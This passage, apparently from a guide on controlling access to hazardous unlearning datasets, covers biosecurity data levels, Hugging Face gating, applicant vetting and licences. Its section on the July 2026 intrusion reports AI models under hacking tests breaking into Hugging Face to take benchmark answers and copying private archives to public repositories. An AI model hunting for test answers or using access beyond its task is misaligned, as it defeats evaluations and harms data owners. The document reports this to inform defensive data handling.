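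The boundaries between levels are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence, because a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from sequence alone. But some models already use only sequences to predict how well viruses reproduce and survive. If this approach works widely, much of the data at BDL-1 could be as useful to an attacker as data at BDL-3. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge this and call their levels a set of hypotheses to test.

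### The dispute over the levels

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, had already argued against restricting training data. Because it's hard to tell which data lead a neural network to a particular prediction, nobody can pick out in advance the data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting, say, how a virus becomes more virulent, while still letting it predict that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The main option left is to remove large amounts of data, which the National Academies expect to hinder research. They recommend more public biological data, which they regard as a strategic national asset.

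Much of the proposal by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues would limit the damage from putting data at the wrong level, though they don't cite this report. They want restrictions to cover only newly created data of a few types, under rules clear enough to leave little to local judgement. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write those rules and revisit them regularly. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. Both provisions respond to problems at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may use genetic data and applicants have little recourse if they are refused.

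All of this makes mistakes easier to correct, but it doesn't answer the objection because it doesn't show that anyone can identify the risky data. A better answer is that the National Academies are discussing data excluded from all model training, whereas the levels would still let approved researchers train models on it. Paperwork might delay a vaccine developer by weeks, but the data would still be available. The experiment on protein models also gives the levels some support. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, while largely preserving their performance on others. This suggests that controls on a whole class of data can work without much damage to the rest of biology. However, they would still affect both harmful and beneficial uses within that class, including the vaccine in the National Academies'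 example. Two of the researchers behind the experiment also helped write the proposal.

Timing is another difficulty. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that the levels might have restricted early studies of how mutations affected the coronavirus's ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but earlier work on related viruses would still have gone through the controls.

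*Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts question whether withholding pathogen data would do much to prevent dangerous capabilities, because methods for designing biological molecules often rely on unrelated or widely available data. If they are right, the levels would burden researchers for little benefit. Only experiments that add and remove particular types of data can settle this, and few exist so far.

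The proposal also has less formal backing than some coverage suggests. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to the *Science* article, they endorsed an appeal to prevent the use of AI for harmful purposes such as bioweapons. That appeal called for controls on access to data, but it came before the article's specific proposals. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, an author of both papers on the levels, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody can track who downloads openly posted data.

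### What carries over to text

The levels apply to new laboratory data that is expensive to produce and that nobody else has yet, so they would not cover most forget corpora. In most of these corpora, only the selection of material is new, so the case for restricting one depends on how much time that selection saves an attacker.

Several parts of the scheme still apply. Sorting by what a model could learn is better than sorting by subject, since a history of smallpox and a laboratory manual share a subject but teach different things. Most material should start with no restrictions. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues also want scientists to classify data before they collect it, which works well for text. A team that decides on access before its experts start choosing documents can avoid leaving the corpus in a shared folder for months.

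The rules for secure facilities need more adjustment for unlearning research. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose barring users from removing the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. All of Us, a large US health research programme described by the National Academies, already forbids researchers to remove any model they build in its environment. But an unlearning project's safest output may be a model that has processed the forget corpus, and publishing that model may be the project's whole purpose. A facility for this work would need a rule that allows unlearned models to leave but not models that have relearned the hazardous knowledge, so it would have to test each model before release.

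### A worked example

Suppose a museum of stage magic wants a language model that can discuss the history of magic without revealing how the tricks work. Exposing a trick stands in for the hazard here. The museum's team has written 500 multiple-choice questions and assembled a forget corpus of 4,000 passages. Of these, 3,900 come from published books, and working magicians wrote the other 100 for the project, describing methods they have never revealed elsewhere. The team also has labels showing how fully each passage explains a trick, 200 prompts designed to get a model to explain tricks, 1,000 answers, and a classifier that recognises explanations. Finally, it has an unlearned model and a copy that relearned the tricks during testing.

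At first the team plans to restrict only the corpus and the answers. Each published passage adds little harm on its own, but experts spent months gathering them, so the collection would save a lot of work for someone who wanted to misuse it. The 100 new methods have no public version, so all of their content counts as added harm.

A colleague from another museum then tries the rebuilding check and finds four problems. The labels identify each passage by book and page, so they amount to a reading list. The classifier could find similar passages in any large collection of scanned books. The relearned model simply explains the tricks when someone asks. Finally, the correct answers to 12 questions give away unpublished methods. The team revises its plan:

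| Item | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 488 questions | Open download | Other teams need them to compare methods, and the answers are in ordinary books |
| 12 questions | Withheld | They reveal unpublished methods |
| 3,900 published passages | Manual approval | Researchers need the text for unlearning, and the collection would save an exposer months |
| 100 unpublished passages | Testing by the museum on others' behalf | Any copy could leak the methods |
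| Labels for the published passages, with random identifiers | Open download | They support the statistics without pointing to a page |
| Key linking identifiers to passages | Manual approval, with the corpus | Only people who have the text can use it |
| Prompts | Manual approval | Testers need the exact wording, which also helps people get explanations out of other models |
| Answers that explain nothing | Open download, after someone reads them | They let others check the scoring |
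| Answers that explain a trick | Withheld, with the scores published | Few researchers need the full text |
| Classifier | Manual approval | Auditors need it, but it can help rebuild the corpus |
| Unlearned model | Open download | Outsiders need to test the safeguard |
| Relearned model | Withheld, with the test results published | It contains the knowledge that the project set out to remove |

The team schedules a review for the following year. By then a television series has explained 60 of the 100 unpublished methods, so the museum moves those passages into the main corpus and publishes the questions that depended on them. It also finds that a new public model can work out many tricks from a video of the performance. The published passages therefore save an exposer much less work than before, and the museum switches their approval from manual to automatic.

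## Hosting a restricted dataset on a model hub

On Hugging Face, the museum could switch its published passages from manual to automatic approval by changing one setting. The page would look much the same to a visitor, but the museum would no longer decide who gets the passages. Automatic approval is the default, so an owner can also leave it on by accident and believe the dataset is restricted.

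### Setting up the gate

The hub handles models and datasets in nearly the same way, as Hugging Face's *Gated models* and Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describe. An owner who wants to decide on each request can proceed as follows:

1. Keep the repository private while uploading the files and preparing the gate.
2. Click "Enable Access request" on the settings page. This step alone produces a gate that admits anyone who asks.
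3. Change approval from automatic to manual.
4. Choose who gets an email about new requests, and whether it arrives immediately or once a day. If an organisation owns the repository, the emails go to its first five administrators unless someone enters another address.
5. Write the conditions and questions that applicants will see.
6. Make the repository public. While it stays private, even people whom the owner has admitted get a "not found" error.

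The fifth step takes place in a block of settings at the top of the dataset card, the page that introduces the dataset. For a forget corpus, the block might look like this:

```yaml
---
extra_gated_heading: "Request access to this corpus"
extra_gated_description: "We review every request, usually within five days"
extra_gated_prompt: "You agree not to pass these files to anyone else."
extra_gated_fields:
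  Institution: text
  Country: country
  Planned use:
    type: select
    options:
      - Unlearning
      - Testing for relearning
      - label: Other
        value: other
  I accept the conditions above: checkbox
---
```

The first three settings supply the heading, a note and the conditions, and the rest create the form. The owner turned on manual approval separately, in the third step. Without that step, applicants would have read that someone reviews every request but received the files immediately.

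An owner who adds no questions learns only each applicant's username and email address. The hub also offers a report that lists each applicant's username, profile name, email address, time of request and current status. The report is useful for keeping records, but it is weak evidence of who the applicants are, because they fill in their own profiles and forms. Hugging Face's *Organizations* suggests gated access for owners who need to track access for licensing or privacy reasons, which is a more modest aim than keeping out applicants who lie.

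The hub grants access only to individuals, so each member of a laboratory has to make a separate request. However, members of the organisation that hosts a dataset can open it without a request unless the owner turns on a separate option that gates them too. Even then, administrators and the person who created the repository keep their access. An organisation that wants to limit a corpus to a few of its staff should check both this option and its list of administrators.

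Applicants request access in a browser. Once approved, they can download the files there or through a program. The program uses a token, a string of characters that replaces the user's password, so someone who steals an approved user's token may also be able to download the files.

Owners can also screen applicants outside the hub. When Meta first released its Llama 2 models, people had to apply on Meta's website. An owner who does this asks applicants for their Hugging Face usernames and runs a script that admits those who pass. The repository must be set to manual approval, because otherwise the hub admits people before the script has checked them.

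An owner who refuses a request can give a reason of up to 200 characters. The applicant can't apply again from the same account, although the owner can reverse the decision. Owners can also withdraw access at any time without notice, whichever kind of approval they use. Withdrawing access does little to prevent misuse under automatic approval, because a user will usually have the files before the owner sees their name.

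A gated repository can also block users in the European Union. This setting is meant for datasets whose licences forbid distribution there. *Hugging Face Gated Datasets*, a catalogue page about the gating feature, dates the guidance on this setting to August 2025. The hub locates users by IP address, so a user can get round the block with a VPN, which routes traffic through another country. The setting therefore adds little protection for hazardous text.

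### Telling a real restriction from a click

Gates on the hub often look stricter than they are. In *Access to gated repositories*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone tried to load a language model's test results with a program. The error message described the dataset as "restricted" and read "you are not in the authorized list". The user already knew that clicking "accept" on the dataset's page would solve the problem, and only wanted to avoid the click. Others pointed out that the documentation allows requests only from a browser, then found an undocumented address that a program could use to make them. The browser requirement is therefore a weak defence against automated sign-ups.

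The banner on a gated page doesn't show whether the owners approve each request by hand. Logged-out visitors to *CyberBioBench-100*, a set of defensive security tasks, see a notice that the repository is "publicly accessible" but that they must accept conditions to open its files. The same notice appears on a page titled *Dataset Access Request*, whose owners require an email giving the applicant's institution, research area and purpose, and then approve each account by hand. These requirements appear only in the card below the banner.

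A more reliable method is to look up the repository's "gated" field, which anyone can read without requesting access. Participants in another forum thread, *How to programmatically determine if a given model requires an API token*, explain how to get it with Hugging Face's software library. For a dataset, the request looks like this:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

info = HfApi().repo_info(
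    "owner/dataset", repo_type="dataset", expand=["gated"]
)
print(info.gated)
```

A dataset's gating field is "auto" or "manual", depending on how access is approved, and "False" if there is no gate. A query has to name this field, because the library may otherwise return an empty value, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the repository is open.

Looking up the access setting of the WMDP biology forget corpus would show what kind of gate, if any, now protects it, though the owner can change the setting at any time. A value of "manual" doesn't show how carefully the owner screens applicants. The value is the same whether the owner phones every applicant's supervisor or approves the whole list each Friday.

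### What remains visible

A gate hides the data preview, the file list and the files themselves. The dataset card and download count stay public. Some details also appear elsewhere on the hub. For example, the Center for AI Safety's collection page shows how many rows the biology forget corpus has.

These figures are harmless, but owners can accidentally reveal much more in the card. The card for *CyberBioBench-100* includes a diagram of the dataset's folders, with the name of the file that holds the test answers. A card for a hazardous corpus might include a few sample passages, a list of topics or the titles of the source papers, all of which are normal in a well-documented dataset. The check on whether an outsider could rebuild the corpus should therefore cover the card too.

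A gate also covers a whole repository. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, a user who has been granted access can download any file in it. Items that need different forms of access therefore need separate repositories. The museum would put its 488 public questions in one and its published passages in another, and would keep the 12 withheld questions off the hub. Organisations on paid plans can also gate a whole collection, so that a single decision grants access to every repository in it. That saves work when the same people need everything, but it would be a poor choice for a collection that mixes a forget corpus with less sensitive material.

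### After the download

Once someone has downloaded the files, the gate no longer controls what happens to them. The computing centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) keeps central copies of gated models such as Google's Gemma to save its researchers from each downloading their own. VUB's *Public datasets* explains that only members of a particular user group can open those copies, and that joining starts with filling in the copyright holder's licence form. Under the same instructions, users set their software to work offline, so it reads the local copy without contacting Hugging Face. If Google withdrew a researcher's access on the hub, that person could still use the local copy until VUB removed them from the group.

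VUB's arrangement is careful, but it relies on VUB to follow it. A less careful recipient could leave the files on a shared drive or upload them to another repository with no gate, and Hugging Face's access report would show neither. Everyone admitted to a repository downloads identical files, so the owner of a leaked corpus can't tell from the text who leaked it. The access report does give the owner a list of people to contact after a leak, if they gave real addresses.

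### The intrusion of July 2026

Access restrictions on a hub also depend on the security of the company that runs it. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) says the models were looking for the answers to the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, and took solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the intruder was identified, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the only customer content accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI's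 technical report confirms that the models read rows from private datasets, obtained private archives, and copied parts of those archives to public repositories.

The breach therefore exposed restricted material, though nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that it included a weapons corpus. A stricter gate would not have helped, since a private repository is already more closed than a gated one. Hugging Face says it has fixed the flaws that let the intruder in, replaced the affected credentials, tightened controls on its servers and sped up its alerts. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

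Owners can reduce their dependence on the hub by encrypting a corpus before they upload it and sending the key separately to each approved applicant. An intruder who copied the file could not read it without the key. The owner has to manage the keys and loses the hub's preview, but these drawbacks are minor because few people should be browsing the file anyway. The incident also matters for benchmarks. Owners who restrict test questions to keep the test valid used to worry mostly about developers training on them, but now a model taking the test may search for the answers itself.

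### Email, archives and secure environments

The simplest alternative to a hub is to send the files directly, as SecureBio did for applicants who filled in its form. The owner needs no public page and can ask follow-up questions before replying. The owner can also give each recipient a slightly different copy to help trace a leaked file to its source, although anyone who edits the text may remove the differences. Direct delivery takes more staff time, and an attachment can remain in a mailbox for years.

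Some of this can run automatically. EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for brain science, emails a data use agreement and a link to anyone who requests certain protected datasets. According to EBRAINS's *Human Data Gateway*, clicking the link accepts the agreement and proves that the person can read email at that address. This is useful evidence if the address belongs to a university, but a free email account would also pass. The steps EBRAINS describes don't include a person deciding whether to grant the request, so they are closer to automatic approval than to SecureBio's form.

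A third option is an encrypted archive with a public password. The README by Li and colleagues links to archives of the WMDP questions and corpora on two file-storage services and gives each password beside its link. It doesn't list the contents of the corpora archive, so it's unclear whether the biology forget corpus is included. Anyone can open the archives, but encryption can keep their text out of training data because a crawler, a program that collects web pages and files in bulk, will normally store an archive without opening it.

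Anyone who reads the README can find the password and open the archive, and so can an AI agent that can browse the web and run commands. The owner can't see who opened the archive or refuse anyone access. The protection against crawlers also ends as soon as one user posts the unpacked text elsewhere. A public password is therefore a sensible, easy way to protect a benchmark from accidental training, but it does not restrict who can read the data.

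Of these options, only analysis in a secure environment lets the owner keep the text. Redivis, a platform for sharing research data, lets data owners require an approved project. Redivis' *data access* explains that researchers must then do all their analysis of the data inside that project. Someone who opens the same work outside an approved project may still be able to see what it contains, but can't run queries or programs on the data.

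If the owner of a forget corpus kept it in such an environment, withdrawing access would work because the researcher would have no copy. A user could still photograph passages on a screen, though copying a whole corpus that way would take a very long time. The owner could prevent this by letting programs read the text while hiding it from users, but researchers would then struggle to work out why a method had failed on particular passages.

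The main obstacle is computing, because the environment needs processors that can train language models. Someone also has to pay for them and check what is taken out of the environment. Unlearning on a model the size of Zephyr-7B takes fairly little computing, since RMU changes only three layers, but testing whether a large model can relearn the material may take many training runs with different settings. A small team that has built a forget corpus is unlikely to have such a facility, so it would need a university, company or government laboratory to host the data and run the checks.

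## Vetting the people who ask

Most owners of a forget corpus will send out copies that they can't reliably get back, so they need to choose recipients carefully. A reviewer has to judge whether applicants are who they claim to be, whether they have a legitimate purpose, and whether they can keep the data safe. It helps to judge these separately, because an applicant who passes one check may fail another. For example, a famous virologist with a legitimate purpose may leave files on an unlocked laptop.

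### What the usual evidence proves

| Question | Usual evidence | What it proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A reply from an institutional email address | The applicant can use an account there | Former members may keep accounts, and thieves can steal passwords |
| Identity | Government ID or a video call | A name goes with a face | Documents and video can be fake |
| Purpose | Publications or conference talks | Someone with that name works in the field | An impostor can borrow the name, and newcomers have no record |
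| Purpose | A project plan or grant | A plausible project exists | A real project can be a cover |
| Purpose | Confirmation from a colleague | Someone else knows about the project | The colleague may be careless or an accomplice |
| Security | A description of storage and signed terms | The applicant knows what the owner expects | Nobody inspects the machine, and habits slip |

Reviewers can easily strengthen an identity check by finding the contact details themselves instead of relying on those the applicant provides, since an impostor can invent a supervisor with a working email address. For example, reviewers can call the department on the number listed on the university's website.

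A reviewer can test whether a project needs the data, even though no document shows what the applicant intends. The US National Cancer Institute did this when it shared data from two large screening trials between 2012 and 2016. According to *Data sharing in clinical trials*, it turned down requests mainly because the available data couldn't support the proposed research. The owner of a forget corpus could ask which model the applicant will use, what they will measure, and why a harmless corpus wouldn't do. Someone testing a new unlearning method can often start with WMDP's public physics passages. These questions will stop people who have no real project, but a competent attacker could answer them, with a language model's help on the wording if needed.

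Evidence about security is usually the weakest, because it consists of the applicant's promises. It helps a little to ask which machine will hold the files, who else can log in to it, whether it makes automatic backups, and who will delete everything at the end. An applicant who can't answer probably hasn't thought about security.

### NTI's framework

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme for matching checks to risk. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The scheme covers AI tools trained on biological data and accounts for both the risk of the tool and how people access it. Some users receive the full model, meaning its code, training data and weights. Others send requests through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the host's machines.

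| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2: low | A general model trained on many kinds of genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3: medium | A model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy to evade immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
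| 4: high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Carter and Butchello want biosecurity experts to help assess each tool, but recognise that many developers can't arrange this. For those developers, they list ways people might misuse eight kinds of tool. A tool may belong at a higher level if it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

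The checks on users are cumulative:

1. For identifiable, legitimate users, the developer confirms an email address or phone number automatically and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. An institutional email address is one sign of this. Membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation can also serve.
2. For users who need a reason, the developer also speaks to them by phone or video, or checks government ID. The developer then looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, and checks that they have completed safety training if any exists.
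3. For users who need a specific project, the developer also checks the plans, using grant documents, evidence of institutional oversight, or a conversation with someone else at the institution who knows about the work.

Even the strictest of these checks is less demanding than those DNA synthesis companies run when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin. The companies often request documents showing that the institution is legitimate, along with signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello describe their list as guidance and accept that decisions will depend on good-faith judgement.

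### What fits a downloadable dataset

Most of the checks on users work equally well for a dataset, but those in the API column do not, because they depend on oversight after approval. Carter and Butchello accept weaker checks for API users because a host can count a user's queries, flag a request involving a dangerous pathogen and cut the user off. Nobody can monitor what a recipient does with a downloaded file, so an owner who sends out copies should follow the stricter column for full models.

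The same problem affects other schemes. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three layers of protection for biological AI tools, modelled on banks' precautions against money laundering. Institutions vouch for their researchers, software screens what the tools produce, and the host watches for suspicious behaviour over time. Of the three, only the vouching would still work for a corpus that users download.

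A file can be recalled only if its recipients cooperate. NIH (2018) describes how the US National Institutes of Health had to remove a dataset from its genetic database. It asked 64 approved users to destroy their copies and any analyses based on them, and confirmed that they had done so. Someone who wanted the data for an attack could have kept a copy and claimed to have destroyed it.

The risk levels also need rewriting for text. A corpus doesn't design anything, so its owner would do better to choose a level based on the corpus's marginal risk. A corpus that experts have selected from published papers might warrant the checks for level 3, while unpublished methods would need at least those for level 4. Carter and Butchello note that developers can sometimes release training data safely because few people can afford to train a model on it. This argument applies poorly to forget corpora,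 since fine-tuning an existing model is cheap.

NTI wants to extend managed access to cover data. Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, supports access tiers for the large biological datasets that researchers will generate in the coming years, but thinks that trying to withdraw data that is already public would probably fail. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans access tiers for both data and tools.

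### Procedures in use

PhiShark2026 (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) contains 67,502 scans of websites, about half of them phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. The saved pages may contain victims' details and attackers' code. Applicants must supply their name, institution, institutional email address, research purpose and intended use. Someone reviews each request by hand and approves it if the purpose is legitimate, the affiliation is identifiable and the applicant accepts the handling rules, which include keeping the files in an isolated environment.

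The request page for Biohub's biological models gives a 30-day limit but no criteria for approval, while the PhiShark2026 paper gives criteria but no time limit. Biohub can more easily correct a vetting mistake because its users work on its own platform, whereas PhiShark2026 users receive the raw files.

A third procedure is closer to what a hazardous corpus needs. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a study in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that DNA companies' screening missed them. Microsoft placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. The material is tiered by hazard, and approved users sign an agreement suited to what they receive.

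This arrangement lets people other than the dataset's creators decide who gets access. A team that reviews its own requests may be tempted to favour friends, refuse competitors, or approve everyone to advance their careers through citations. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly want a neutral body to enforce the rules for pathogen data, instead of the agencies that fund the research. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme indefinitely and arranged for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Few academic teams could afford that, but any team can decide who will answer requests after its grant ends.

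### The NIH precedent

NIH has long vetted researchers, though to protect patients' privacy. Its All of Us programme has three tiers. Anyone can browse summary statistics in the public tier. The Registered Tier contains records on individuals, as the University of Hawaii's *All of Us Researcher Workbench* explains. According to slides from NHMA, a US medical association, the Controlled Tier adds genomic data and the real dates of health events.

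Researchers can apply for either of All of Us' upper tiers only if their institution has signed an agreement. They then set up a secure login, prove their identity through an online service, take a course on responsible research and sign a code of conduct. The programme's time estimates for these steps total 50 to 130 minutes. The Controlled Tier requires further training, according to All of Us' *How to Register*. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) recommends the system as a model for other federal data. However, it describes the Registered Tier as having no institutional check, which contradicts the programme's instructions.

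The listed steps don't include approval of each project in advance. Researchers write a description of their work, and All of Us publishes it in a directory. This is fast and lets colleagues notice a project that makes no sense. The owner of a forget corpus should be more cautious about publishing such a directory, because thieves could use a public list of recipients to choose targets. All of Us can accept the risk of quick approvals partly because researchers analyse the data on its own platform.

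NIH's genetic database, dbGaP, is a closer match because approved users can download the data. According to NIH's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data*, an official at the applicant's institution must approve a request before an NIH committee considers it. The wait can be long. In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey of 80 dbGaP users, 30 received their data within three months of first applying and another 30 in three to four months. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019) reports that straightforward applications take two to three months on average and that complicated ones have taken up to six.

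Committees account for only part of this. Applicants at the University of California, Santa Cruz, needed several levels of internal approval, including a review by the university's lawyers. A researcher quoted in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management* reported that several committees decided within one to three business days, while one for cancer data took two months.

Outright refusals seem fairly rare in the closest available figures. The National Cancer Institute approved 199 of 215 requests for one screening trial (93%) and 214 of 240 for the other (89%). dbGaP committees can send back an incomplete or unclear request for revision, according to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*. This gives honest applicants a chance to fix a badly written form.

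NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests for genetic data up to July 2018, or about 0.1%. This suggests that ordinary researchers mostly follow the rules. It is much weaker evidence about determined attackers, because NIH counted only the violations it found, and people who wanted genetic data for research differ from people who might want a weapons corpus.

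### An invented example of errors

Suppose the owner of a forget corpus receives 400 requests a year, two of them from people with bad intent. The reviewer's check stops 80% of the bad applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. All these figures are invented. In general, if N people apply, b of them have bad intent, the check stops a share s of those, and it wrongly refuses a share f of the rest, then on average

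bad applicants stopped = b × s = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6

honest applicants refused = (N − b) × f = 398 × 0.05 ≈ 20

So the reviewer refuses about 12 honest people for every bad one. At 20 minutes per request, reviewing takes about 133 hours a year, or between three and four weeks of full-time work. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Bad applicants stopped per year | Bad applicants approved per year | Honest applicants refused per year |
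|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Two bad applicants every ten years | 0.16 | 0.04 | 20 |
| The check stops only 40% of bad applicants | 0.8 | 1.2 | 20 |
| The check wrongly refuses 1% of honest applicants | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4 |

Whether the check is worthwhile depends most on the number of bad applicants, which is the figure an owner is least likely to know. If only two apply in ten years, the reviewer does the same amount of work but refuses about 125 honest people for each bad applicant stopped. Reducing wrongful refusals is a safer use of effort, because it helps however many bad applicants there are.

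A check that stops 80% of bad applicants is still likely to let one through if enough of them apply. If ten apply over five years, each with an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One may be enough to defeat the restriction, because that person can pass the file to others.

Stricter checks take longer. If a video call and a conversation with a colleague brought each review to 90 minutes, 400 requests a year would need 600 hours, about a third of a full-time job. Few committees are set up to handle this much work. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of people who serve on data access committees, found that 57% of the committees received fewer than ten requests a month. The invented owner gets about 33 a month. In the same survey, 71% of members said their job descriptions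 didn't explicitly include the work.

### For and against relying on affiliation

The quickest way to vet applicants is to rely on their institutions. Feldman and colleagues argue that universities, companies and laboratories already vet their researchers through hiring, training and ethics review, and know them better than a host does. Institutions also have something to lose, because a host could cut off all their researchers if they repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool. Feldman and colleagues also propose that hosts share lists of excluded users, so that someone caught by one host couldn't move to another.

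A state could set up a front institution, and no access system fully solves the problem of a malicious insider. An institution also doesn't necessarily know what its employees will do with a file. At a large university, the official who signs the form may never have met the applicant.

Vetting by affiliation tends to favour people who already have advantages. Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy are often biased towards well-resourced, established institutions and against newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The average error rate can hide this bias. In the invented example, suppose 40 of the 400 applicants have no institution and receive 15 of the 20 wrongful refusals. The reviewer would wrongly refuse more than a third of them, but under 2% of everyone else.

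Feldman and colleagues see little reason for unaffiliated people to have independent access to tools that could design pandemic agents, since using the designs requires a laboratory. This argument is less convincing for a forget corpus, because unlearning research needs only an open-weight model and some computing time, and a person can do it well at home.

On balance, affiliation is useful mainly for accountability. It gives the owner someone to contact if the applicant disappears or a copy leaks, but it reveals little about intent. An owner can therefore accept other arrangements that provide the same accountability.

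### The hard cases

Independent researchers can ask an institution to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues propose that the sponsor vet the person and the project, submit the request and take responsibility for oversight. They also regard an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of possible risk. That seems unfair, because an institution gains little from sponsoring a stranger and may refuse simply to avoid the paperwork. Applicants without a sponsor could offer published code, two referees whom the reviewer contacts independently, and a video call. If doubts remain, the dataset's owner could run the applicant's experiment and send back the results.

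Students present the opposite problem, because their institutional email addresses pass an automatic check even though universities admit undergraduates without vetting them as researchers. The best solution is for a supervisor to apply and take responsibility for the copy, much as SecureBio's form requires academics to name a principal investigator. The supervisor should also keep the files on a machine that the student can't take when they graduate.

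Small institutions may have no contracts office, ethics board or well-known name. Carter and Butchello suggest looking at an unfamiliar organisation's website, and one of their interviewees thought a human should assess the evidence instead of an automated system. Owners should be careful about copying the All of Us list of eligible institutions, which covers academic, health care, non-profit and government bodies but leaves out ordinary companies. Companies, including very small ones, do much of the research on unlearning.

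Export restrictions may prevent the owner from sending the file to applicants from some countries, even though a person's nationality is not evidence of bad intent. Feldman and colleagues recommend refusing people and organisations on specific government lists, such as those for sanctions and terrorism, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. These grounds are clear, but a match on a common name needs checking.

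Carter and Butchello note that export controls can apply to non-public databases shared internationally. Restricting a corpus might therefore create a legal problem that publishing it would have avoided. An owner should get legal advice before accepting applications and list any countries it can't serve, so that people there don't send identity documents unnecessarily.

Some foreign applicants fail for practical reasons. N.C. A&T's *All of Us Research Program*, a library guide, warns that the identity check may require a US social security number and a state-issued ID. In any case, only US-based institutions can sign the agreement, according to AACN's *How to Gain Institutional Access to the All of Us Dataset*. A dataset owner can avoid the ID problem by accepting a passport shown on a video call. Identity checks may also put off honest people. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said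 that some scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Owners can reduce that worry by collecting as little personal information as possible and deleting copies of identity documents after the check.

### Criteria, deadlines and appeals

Feldman and colleagues leave deadlines and appeals to each host, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues want both guaranteed. For a small team, the guarantees can be simple. A page of published criteria would tell applicants what evidence to send, including alternatives for those without an institution. Publishing the criteria would also help attackers prepare, but not much if the criteria depend on facts that an independent person has to confirm. The owner can leave out the warning signs that prompt a closer look.

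Reviewers also need a deadline. The Dementias Platform UK, which handles requests for data from many health studies, set a target of 28 days for the studies' committees. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports a median of 28 days and a mean of 40, so about half of the decisions met the target and some took far longer. When a deadline passes, the request should go to a second reviewer. The researcher who complained about NIH's cancer committee suggested temporary access for people stuck in a queue, but they could copy the files and keep them after their access ended.

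A refused applicant should get a reason and a chance to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. In the invented example, a half-hour call with each of the 21 or 22 people refused would add about 11 hours a year. If the calls corrected three-quarters of the mistakes, wrongful refusals would fall from 20 to 5. Some bad applicants would appeal too, so the second reviewer should look for new evidence, such as a referee or sponsor, rather than a better-written account of the same project.

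## Writing the licence and terms of use

Approving an applicant does not settle what they may do with the files. The owner can set limits through a copyright licence, a use-restricting licence or a data use agreement, which differ mainly in whom they bind.

| Instrument | What it does | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright licence, such as MIT | Lets people copy and share a work, usually on light conditions | Anyone who copies the work, however they got it | A copyright claim |
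| Use-restricting licence | Gives the same permission but rules out certain uses | Anyone who copies the work, including later recipients | Loss of permission, then a copyright claim |
| Data use agreement | Records a recipient's promises about purpose, storage, sharing and deletion | Only those who accept it, and their employer if they had authority to sign | Loss of access, a demand for deletion, or a contract claim |

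*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) includes a sample use-restricting licence, adapted from the open-source Apache licence for software. Anyone who passes the software on must include the same restrictions. This suits an owner who cares how a work is used but doesn't mind how many copies exist. The owner of a forget corpus usually wants to limit the copies as well.

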